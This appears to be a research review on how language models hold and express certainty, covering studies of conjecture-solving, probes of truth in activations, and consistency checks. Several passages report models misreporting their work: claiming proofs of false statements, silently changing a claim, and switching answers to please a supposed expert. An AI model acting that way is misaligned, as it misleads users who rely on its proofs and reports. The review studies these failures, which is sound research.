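In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) avoided selection bias. They collected 1,924 apparently open conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers at random, and took one conjecture from each.

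GPT-5.6 Sol tried every conjecture first and had to return a verdict of proof, counterexample or unresolved. The instructions said a flawed proof was far worse than an honest "unresolved". GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the remaining conjectures, with access to the earlier attempts, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained.

| Pass | Proof | Counterexample | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
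| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 49 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 11 | 15 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 11 | 6 | 75 |
| Total | 55 | 70 | 75 |

Nobody knows how many of the 125 claimed solutions are correct. Each solution went to a new copy of the model that produced it for review, and 84% passed. The copy may make the same mistakes as the original, and no expert checked the results. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of solved problems.

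Some of the correct counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single vertex or the one-element group, which the mathematicians who made the conjectures had probably meant to exclude. The reviewing models judged that a specialist would routinely try about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes. Several of the proofs concerned conjectures that later preprints had already settled.

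GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to settle 41% of these conjectures on its first attempt, while a version of the same model solved 10.3% of the ones that Khaitan and colleagues gave it. The two figures are hard to compare because the first counts claims, while the second counts solutions checked in Lean. The conjectures also differ, since a recent preprint may contain some that nobody has seriously tried to prove.

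A verdict roughly indicates a model's credence in its own answer, and "unresolved" means that credence is too low to make a claim. Measuring calibration would also require a probability and a reliable check. The study does include one forecast of success. When they built the collection, Jenne and colleagues had a language model score how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The scores averaged 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, with a lot of overlap.

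*OEIS Open* (2026) uses a stricter check on conjectures about integer sequences, accepting only a proof of the formalised conjecture or of its negation. But a single mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures, and related conjectures may be true or false together. That would make calibration hard to judge, for the reason Garrabrant and colleagues gave with their blocks of sentences that share a truth value.

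### Proofs of false statements

A more direct sign of misplaced certainty is a "proof" of something false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) made the first systematic measurement of such proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They took problems from 2025 competitions, used a language model to turn them into plausible falsehoods, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check the results. In one case, the task changed from proving that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root to proving that it has none.

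GPT-5 did best but still claimed to prove 28.5% of the 501 false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to prove 70.1%. Models mostly did worse on problems whose original version they could not solve. Among the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false version 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.2% of the time when it could not.

Stated confidence was little help in catching these errors. Petrov and colleagues collected 16 responses to each problem from two Qwen models and kept either the most confident response or the least confident one. At best, this lowered the rate of false proofs by 6.4 percentage points.

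Newer models do much better, even though the material is harder. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the MathArena platform, which includes BrokenArXiv, a test that uses false statements derived from recent research papers. In the test's first versions, a language model produced these statements by altering true theorems, and some of the errors were easy to find. One false claim about a puzzle on graphs fails when the graph is a square. Claude Opus 4.6 still claimed to prove it in one of four attempts, and in two others corrected it without saying so.

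Since August 2026 the test has used claims that mathematicians actually made and a new paper refutes, such as disproved conjectures. The model is asked to try to prove each claim. It gets full marks for calling the claim false, two thirds for stating that it has no proof or has changed the claim, one third for changing the claim without saying so, and nothing for claiming a proof. A model that always stated that it had no proof would score 66.7%.

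| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proofs in 168 responses to the August statements. It called the statement false in 77 responses and reported being unable to prove it in the other 91. On a companion test with exact answers, it labelled all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses.

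Mathematical ability alone doesn't explain the scores. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 82% and 88% on the companion test, far higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it more often claimed to have proved false statements than Kimi did.

### Wrong credence or deference

A model that "proves" a falsehood may give it a high credence, or it may just be doing what the user asked. Petrov and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking Qwen3-4B to prove the negation of each false statement, which it attempted 97.7% of the time. Since it had also claimed to prove 55.5% of the false statements themselves, it must have gone along with both a statement and its negation in at least 53% of cases. They call this clear evidence of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

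The result shows that the request largely determined what Qwen3-4B tried to prove, but not that the model internally assigned the false statements a low credence. It may have had no settled credence in them, or one that changed with the request.

Such movement can be reasonable, because people who ask for a proof usually ask about something true, as in a textbook exercise. If 95% of such requests concern true statements, a reader who can find neither a proof nor a counterexample may sensibly give the statement a probability of 0.95. That would also explain why models accept more falsehoods when the problem is too hard for them. It does not excuse giving an invalid proof, because the user's request should not make a model more confident in its own argument.

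In a better test, Dekoninck and colleagues asked some models whether each of the 56 false statements in the March 2026 version of BrokenArXiv was true or false. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 60.7% of them correctly. It had scored only 13.8% when asked to prove them, even though admitting failure would have earned full marks under the rules at that time. So it must often have shown deference by trying to prove statements that it would have called false if asked.

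Gemini misjudged the remaining 39.3% even when it was free to call them false, so deference can't explain those errors. It judged 81.3% of the true originals correctly, which suggests that it leaned towards accepting anything that sounded like a theorem. GLM 5.1 and Step 3.5 Flash leaned the same way, and Step was right only 46.9% of the time overall, no better than guessing. Wrong credences and deference both contributed to these models' errors.

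Petrov and colleagues also found that models will claim to prove a false theorem even when it does not seem to come from the user. They edited a conversation so that the model seemed to have proposed the theorem itself, then asked for a proof. GPT-5's rate of false proofs hardly changed, but the rates for weaker models rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a statement was true before proving it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34.4 percentage points. The model could evidently detect many of the errors but did not do so unprompted.

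GPT-6.1 Sol's response depends far more on whether the statement is true. Dekoninck and colleagues asked it to prove 53 false statements from September and the 53 corresponding true ones, twice each.

| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits that the proof is incomplete | 34 | 49 |
| Rejects the statement | 2 | 55 |

GPT-6.1 Sol judged the statement true or false in 129 of the 212 responses, and 125 of those judgments (97%) were correct. Nobody checked the 70 proofs of true statements, and some may contain mistakes.

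All four errors came from one pair of statements. GPT-6.1 Sol relied on a 1996 theorem that mathematicians had accepted until the new paper gave a counterexample. Its confidence in the false statement was what the published literature would have justified, rather than a result of deference to the user or a slip in reasoning.

### Credence in named conjectures

No published study appears to have measured how probable language models consider well-known conjectures such as Goldbach's. The closest evidence is an informal exercise in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an undated company web page, in which six models voted on whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. GLM 5 voted "true", citing more than 10 trillion zeros on the critical line and the hypothesis's many links to other parts of mathematics. The votes don't give probabilities, and GLM 5's argument repeats what mathematicians have often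 written.

Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's Lean proof of November 2026 showed that they were right. Repeating the majority view would have given the wrong answer on Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), mathematicians widely believed this conjecture until a language model found a counterexample in May 2026. In July, language models proved the cycle double cover conjecture about graphs and disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry.

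Researchers could use these results for a proper test by asking models whose training ended before 2026 for the probability of each conjecture settled since, then comparing the answers with the outcomes. They could also ask about equivalent forms and negations of each conjecture, to test coherence on the necessary truths where it is hardest to achieve. The sample would not be representative of open conjectures in general, because a single counterexample can settle a conjecture quickly, so false ones may be over-represented.

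## What a model's internal activations show about truth

When a language model claims to prove a false statement, its output alone can't show whether the model internally represents the statement as false. Researchers can look for such a representation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and giving probabilities for the next token. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of these numbers for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

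These experiments need access to the activations, so most of them use small or older open models. The largest are 70-billion-parameter models from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 series, and most of the others have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### How to train a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train theirs in four steps:

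1. They collect statements with known answers, half true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They give each statement to the model and record one layer's activations at the final full stop. In these models each token can draw only on the text up to that point, so the full stop is the one position that can reflect the whole statement.
3. They subtract the average activations over all the training statements, which leaves a list h for each statement.
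4. They search for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, that makes the following probability high for true statements and low for false ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight in w and adding the results. If each list had only two numbers, with h = (0.5, −1) and w = (2, −1), then w·h would be 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, and p would be about 0.88. The real test of the probe uses statements that were not in its training data.

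The list w is also a direction in activation space. It is a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones. Researchers usually measure this separation with AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the statements. A probe that gave 0.51 to every true statement and 0.49 to every false one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, so a high AUROC is no evidence of near-certainty or calibration.

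A probe might detect a pattern that the model never learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing all of Llama 3.1 8B's parameters with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, though it may only correlate with truth.

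Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) developed an influential early method that needed no true/false labels. They searched a model's activations for a direction on which a statement and its negation get opposite values. In effect, they trained a probe to satisfy negation complementarity, which requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would meet that requirement, so they also penalized indecisive answers.

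However, the method could equally find a direction for popular opinion, because when most people believe a statement, few believe its negation. Bao and colleagues accept that probes trained with labels probably also pick up a mixture of truth and popular opinion. Researchers could use mathematics to separate the two, because some widely believed conjectures, such as Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, have turned out to be false.

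### Negated statements

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2024 that probes of an earlier design failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. A probe that handles "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France" is not detecting truth. Models have had similar trouble with "not" in their answers, and their activations give some idea of where in the network it arises.

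Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements that place a city in a country. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they gave nearly every false statement a higher score than nearly every true one.

One would expect this from a probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Paris and France do, so the probe could score both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" close to 1, even though only the first is true. If these scores were treated as probabilities, they would sum to nearly 2.

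The problem disappears in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues compared a general truth direction with a "polarity" direction, on which true and false swap places when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 and concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions. Poulis and colleagues argue that this two-dimensional representation is a temporary stage in the computation.

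*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that a direction separating "Y" from "not Y" appears in the early layers, and that later layers play little role in negation. Together, the two studies suggest that Llama 3.1 8B encodes the word "not" early and combines it with the relevant fact by about the middle of the network.

Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to weak models, not to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions.

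| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

More capable models clearly did better, but the threshold was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as transfer. Bao and colleagues also probed only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity direction still as strong as the general one. Probes a few layers later in the same model might have transferred to more topics. Some of the apparent difference in capability may therefore reflect how far each model's processing had progressed by the chosen layer.

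### Five kinds of truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one probe can cover different kinds of truth. Its main model is Llama 3.3 70B, and its statements include necessary truths as well as ordinary facts.

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
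| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Probes trained and tested on one kind of statement had AUROCs above 0.95, and they transferred well to the other four kinds. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. So the probes detect something common to "a triangle has three sides" and "humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes". Ying and colleagues did not test whether the activations also distinguish truths that could not have been false from those that could. Most of their logical examples are also short and familiar enough for a model to recall without working them out.

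The probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again with a note saying that a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases. Ying and colleagues counted these switches as lies and compared them with cases where the model kept its answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55, little better than guessing.

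Calling these answers lies assumes that the model still held the view it gave in its first answer. Someone who hears that a physics professor disagrees may sensibly change their mind. If the model did the same, a probe that detected its current view would find no lie. Ying and colleagues got much the same result when they kept only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, but a model can also change its mind about a correct answer when an expert disagrees. The same ambiguity arose when models "proved" false theorems at a user's request.

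Further training seems to make sycophantic answers harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version, which had received further training.

A probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They extracted the general ones by training a probe on all the data, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating. They then trained separate probes on what was left of the activations, and these worked almost only for the kind of statement they were trained on. The best general direction was least accurate on logical statements, at 85%.

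They next tested whether these directions affect a model's answers. They added a multiple of one direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specialised directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. This is some evidence against the idea that the model's answers depend on a single internal representation of truth. But the test used only factual questions, and the general direction had been fitted partly to sycophancy, which may explain why it lowered the ratio.

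### Statements that take several steps to check

People can tell that a triangle has three sides without calculating anything. Poulis and colleagues looked at equations with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52" and "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". The false equations were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate would often miss the error.

Probes detected truth much later in the network for equations than for simple facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4, but the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 and became strong only in later layers. The one-operation probe did worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Even a probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on those with three.

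The same thing happened with facts when the model had to count. For "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", the AUROC was about 1. With five cities in the list it was 0.82, and most of the drop came between two cities and three. A model can check that both cities in a list of two are in France, but with three it has to keep track of how many are.

This fits the theoretical limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass. But Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could correctly label these statements true or false in their answers. A weak probe result might mean that the model never computed whether a statement was true, or that the activations encode this in a form that a linear formula cannot detect. Harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

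The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. Asking about correctness also helped some probes to transfer. A probe trained on two-operation equations transferred only weakly without the question, but with it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, their negations and pairs of facts. So a probe, like every other readout, depends on wording.

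### The validation gap

A model's activations can contain the right answer to a sum even when the model approves a wrong one. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied this in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They wrote short problems that required adding two single-digit numbers, gave each a worked solution, and asked each model whether the solution was valid. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples.

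All four models gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves. They were also fairly good at spotting an error that appeared in only one place, such as a solution that gives 5 + 8 = 13 and then 16 apples. Average accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%, depending on the model. When the same wrong number appeared in both places, all four had great difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B usually called the wrong solution valid and got only 12% of these cases right.

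To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which parts of the network affected the verdict. They found attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that responded when the digits of the stated sum matched those of the final answer. These "consistency heads" compare the two numbers but do not check the addition. They then took solutions with the same error in the stated sum and the final answer, and replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from solutions with the error in only one place. After this change, Qwen2.5-1.5B detected many more of the errors. Replacing the activations of six other heads, chosen at random, did not have this effect.

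The model's own calculation did not help because it came too late. The comparison takes place in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from the higher layers. By the time the network has computed 13, it has already compared 16 with 16. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, and the model's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

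Qwen2.5-1.5B thus completes "5 + 8 =" with 13 but also accepts 16 as valid. Better arithmetic wouldn't necessarily remove this contradiction, since the model already adds perfectly. Written reasoning should help, because it makes the late layers' result available to the early layers on the next pass. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test whether written reasoning helps, and larger models may check sums differently.

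Probes can also detect errors in a model's own arithmetic. Yucheng Sun and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three-digit additions and could read the correct sum from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that in longer calculations, probes could detect when a calculation was running on corrupted input, but the models' stated confidence depended almost entirely on whether the final output looked plausible.

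### Whether activations reveal more than answers do

Results like these encourage the view that a model's activations contain information about truth that its outputs don't reflect, but this is hard to establish because a probe, unlike the model, is trained on examples labeled with the correct answers, which gives it an advantage.

The advantage matters most for calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict whether Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing, would answer correctly. On new questions from the same collection, the probe's calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Fitting almost any score to known outcomes, as Ma and colleagues did with token probabilities, would produce part of this improvement.

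The probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions that it had not been trained on. Qwen3-14B got only 6.6% of these right, and the calibration error was 0.075 for the probe and 0.661 for stated confidence. But a probe can get a low calibration error on hard questions by giving nearly every answer a low score. For another model, Ministral 3 8B, the probe was not very good at picking out the few correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.628 on SimpleQA.

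A fair test compares a probe with a method that gets the same training but uses only visible information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that a simple classifier using ten features of the answer's text matched or beat probes at predicting whether the answer was right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with features of the question, such as its category. Activations predicted correctness better than those features by at most about three percentage points, a difference within the noise.

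*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also describes a task in which the wording of an answer gives no clue to whether it is correct. The model has to judge a claim about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. On long paths, a score based on the model's output reached 0.54 and the probe reached 0.58, where 0.50 is guessing. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, the output score was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70. On this task, the activations contained information that the output did not fully express, but only when the model had made some progress on the problem.

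It is unsettled whether a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output uses. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) argued that they do, but the October 2026 version of the same paper is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

A probe that outperforms every other readout does not necessarily measure the model's credence. Researchers fit each probe to their own labels, and two probes trained on different statements can give the same sentence different scores even though the model has not changed. Hofweber and colleagues define credence by the probabilities of a model's answers, which a probe's scores may not match. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that the two differ. Miao and Ungar found that the direction that predicted whether an answer was accurate was nearly at right angles to the direction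 behind the model's stated confidence.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than what it was trained to find. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 23 × 17 = 391. The last digit of the answer, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21. A probe for the last digit might therefore be detecting the 21, and the model might have no separate representation of the 1.

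Kumar and colleagues studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They looked for quantities such as digits, carries and partial products, and applied four tests:

- A probe can detect the quantity in the activations.
- The activations form a recognisable shape as the quantity varies, such as a helix.
- The evidence for that shape gets stronger when researchers remove related quantities, like the 21 in the example.
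- Removing the shape changes the model's output.

Probes detected the quantity from unaltered activations in 89% of 1,620 cases, where a case is one quantity at one layer of one model in one task. The later tests were much harder to pass. Kumar and colleagues could apply the test of related quantities to 1,330 cases, counting each way of preparing the activations separately. In 81% of these, the shape seemed to come from a related quantity. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases (3.5%) passed all four tests.

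Kumar and colleagues point out that the low figure is partly due to strict thresholds. A shape that comes from a related quantity can still affect the model's output, and removing such shapes changed the output about as often as removing the others. The quantities were also parts of a calculation, and nobody has applied all four tests to a truth direction. Probes for truth have mostly passed only the first test, which digits and carries pass almost every time.

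## Ways to make a model's certainty more reliable

People increasingly act on language models' conclusions without being able to check them. Andrews and Sarkar mention life decisions that depend on how likely a natural disaster or an economic event is, and suggest that users may simply trust that the model's forecasts are consistent with each other. A user can't know whether 0.7 is the right probability for an event in 2035, but can see that something is wrong if the model also gives a probability of 0.5 that the event won't happen.

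### Consistency checks as oversight

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using such contradictions to oversee systems whose individual decisions people cannot judge. Each check needs a relation between questions that a person can verify, and a rule for what that relation implies about the right answers. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

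Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. They generated 200,000 such positions. Some rotation or reflection changed the rating by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of them, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. A search that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. A beginner can recognise these mistakes, even though no human could have given the right rating.

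A contradiction between a model's answers doesn't show which one to distrust. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) notes that a Dutch book against two forecasts doesn't imply that either is inaccurate. Potash compared models' direct answers with the answers implied by their other probabilities. When the two differed greatly, Gemini 3.8 Flash's implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

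Contradictions matter more near certainty, and Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a measure that reflects this. Suppose a model gives a statement and its negation 0.5 and 0.6, and gives another such pair 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums miss 1 by 0.10. But raising 0.01 to 0.11 makes the event eleven times as likely, while lowering 0.6 to 0.5 changes little. The measure is the profit that a bettor can guarantee when payouts depend on the logarithms of the prices. For probabilities p and q it equals

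−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second.

Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with fewer violations also had better Brier scores. For some checks on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. They also tested whether making a model more consistent makes it more accurate, using a program that adjusts the model's forecasts until related answers agree. The adjusted forecasts obeyed the laws the program used, but did no better on other laws and were no more accurate.

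Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, the share of these pairs whose probabilities missed a sum of 1 by more than 0.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But the share of questions where its probabilities differed by more than 0.2 across paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The main weakness of consistency checks is that they can miss a model that is consistently wrong. Dragonevskiy gives the example of someone who coherently believes the Earth is flat. A bettor who knows only logic could not construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a profit) against this person. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks is no reason to trust a model absolutely.

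Consistency checks can miss errors about theorems because they check too little. If a model accepts the axioms but assigns a probability of 0.99 to a statement they refute, its credences conflict. Exposing that conflict requires a disproof, which a few rewordings of the statement won't provide.

### Training against a bettor

Ordinary training scores each answer separately. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes adding a second term for disagreement between answers:

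total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × inconsistency.

The number λ sets how much weight consistency gets. The ordinary penalty is still needed because without it a model could satisfy many consistency rules with trivial answers, such as a probability of 0.5 for every statement.

Earlier versions of this idea used fixed lists. Dragonevskiy cites Diego Calanzone and colleagues (2024), who based the penalty on a set of facts and logical rules, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021), who penalised models for answering paraphrases differently. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains for agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour.

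Dragonevskiy uses a bettor instead of a fixed list, and the penalty is the profit the bettor can guarantee. He wrote down the criteria for success before each of his five experiments, though in his own files and not in a public registry.

The first measured four chat models before any such training: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Dragonevskiy asked them questions in English and Russian about real facts and invented things. He had decided to abandon the project if every model's median guaranteed profit was below 0.05. The highest was 0.024, so by his rule the project should have ended.

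He accepted that verdict and then looked at what the median had hidden. Bets between an English and a Russian version of the same question gained 0.15 per unit staked on average against the smallest model, which means that its two probabilities differed by about 0.30. The same model did even worse on negation in Russian, where the median profit was 0.47 out of a possible 0.50. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but bettors could typically gain more than 0.40 on the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. Since Dragonevskiy found these patterns only after the planned test had failed, they needed confirmation. (The bets also exposed a bug. A Cyrillic answer letter shared its first token with the Russian word for "true", which had inverted some of the answers in an earlier run.)

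In the second experiment, he trained small add-ons to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four runs used only facts. Four others used the same data but added a penalty for the profit that the best possible bettor could make by betting on negations and between the two languages. On new statements, the median profit from negation bets was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it.

In half of the runs with the bettor, the model left the bettor nothing to gain, but only by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. These models did no better than chance on questions that chain two comparisons, such as whether A is higher than C if A is higher than B and B is higher than C. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave 0.5 to every statement, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

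The third experiment added a calibration term, μ(p − t)², where p is the model's probability for a statement and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. The term applied only to statements whose truth Dragonevskiy knew, and to their negations. The table compares the results. Its figures for the bettor alone come from the second experiment, and the others come from the third.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and calibration |
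|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between languages (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chained comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 70.4% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs with all three terms were stable, exactly the number Dragonevskiy had required. The model also became more coherent on three-statement bets about comparisons, which the training had not targeted, although it was already nearly coherent on those before training. Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent.

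Dragonevskiy credits the calibration term with preventing the collapse. But in this experiment he also started saving a copy of the model every 200 steps and keeping the one with the best combined score for accuracy and coherence, which would reject collapsed copies even without the calibration term. No run used the bettor and this selection procedure without the calibration term, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

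The fourth experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model, where the results were less reliable. The profit on negation disappeared, but one of the four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. In a later trial with different weights for the terms, all four runs were stable, which suggests that each size of model needs its own settings.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the ideal bettor with a small neural network, returning to the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On each turn the network could choose among four genuine Dutch books and four decoys, which paired unrelated statements and so guaranteed no profit. It saw only the prices and surface features, such as the word "not" and the overlap between sentences. By the end it put about 75% of its stake on the genuine books, up from about 50%, and the model it trained was roughly as coherent as one trained against the ideal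 bettor. This matters for ordinary text, where nobody can list all the related statements in advance, but so far Dragonevskiy has tested the method only on statements generated from templates.

The fifth experiment measured the effect of each term. The calibration term alone cut the median profit on negation from 0.282 to 0.118 but did not narrow the gap between languages, so the bettor was responsible for narrowing it. The method also worked on another company's model, Phi-3.5. Dragonevskiy then changed the Russian phrase for negation from "it is not the case that" to "it is false that", which the model had not seen in training. The profit rose from almost zero to 0.005, still far below the 0.126 for a model without the bettor, so what the model learned depended a little on the phrase but mostly carried over to the new one.

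Dragonevskiy also re-examined the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, whose median profit in the first experiment had been almost zero. It was almost completely certain about most items, though the items included statements about invented things, for which 0.5 is often the honest answer. A model that gives every statement a credence of 1 treats paraphrases alike and gives a conjunction the same credence as its parts, so most of the bets in the first experiment, all except the negation bets, would have revealed no problem. Some of the apparent gain in coherence from small to large Qwen models was therefore a gain in confidence. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly and was much surer about real things than invented ones.

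Replacing a model's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones after it has answered takes less compute than training. On the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2% but lowered it on paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is compatible with Joyce's result that incoherent credences always have a more accurate coherent alternative, because Joyce measured accuracy by the squared gaps between credences and truth values, while Dragonevskiy counted right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives a false statement a probability of 0.3 in one wording and 0.8 in another. Averaging makes both 0.55, which lowers the sum of squared gaps from 0.73 to about 0.61 but makes both answers wrong instead of one.

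### LawZero's objective

LawZero, the AI safety organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to build a penalty for inconsistency into a model's main training. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05.

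The plan starts with software that would record measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems in the data as facts, and nearly everything else as reports of what someone said. A forum post denying that 0.999… equals 1 would be recorded as "this person wrote that 0.999… is less than 1". Whether the claim is true would be a separate, unobserved variable. For a perfect predictor of text, the probability of a claim depends on the style of the text around it, and the plan is meant to prevent this.

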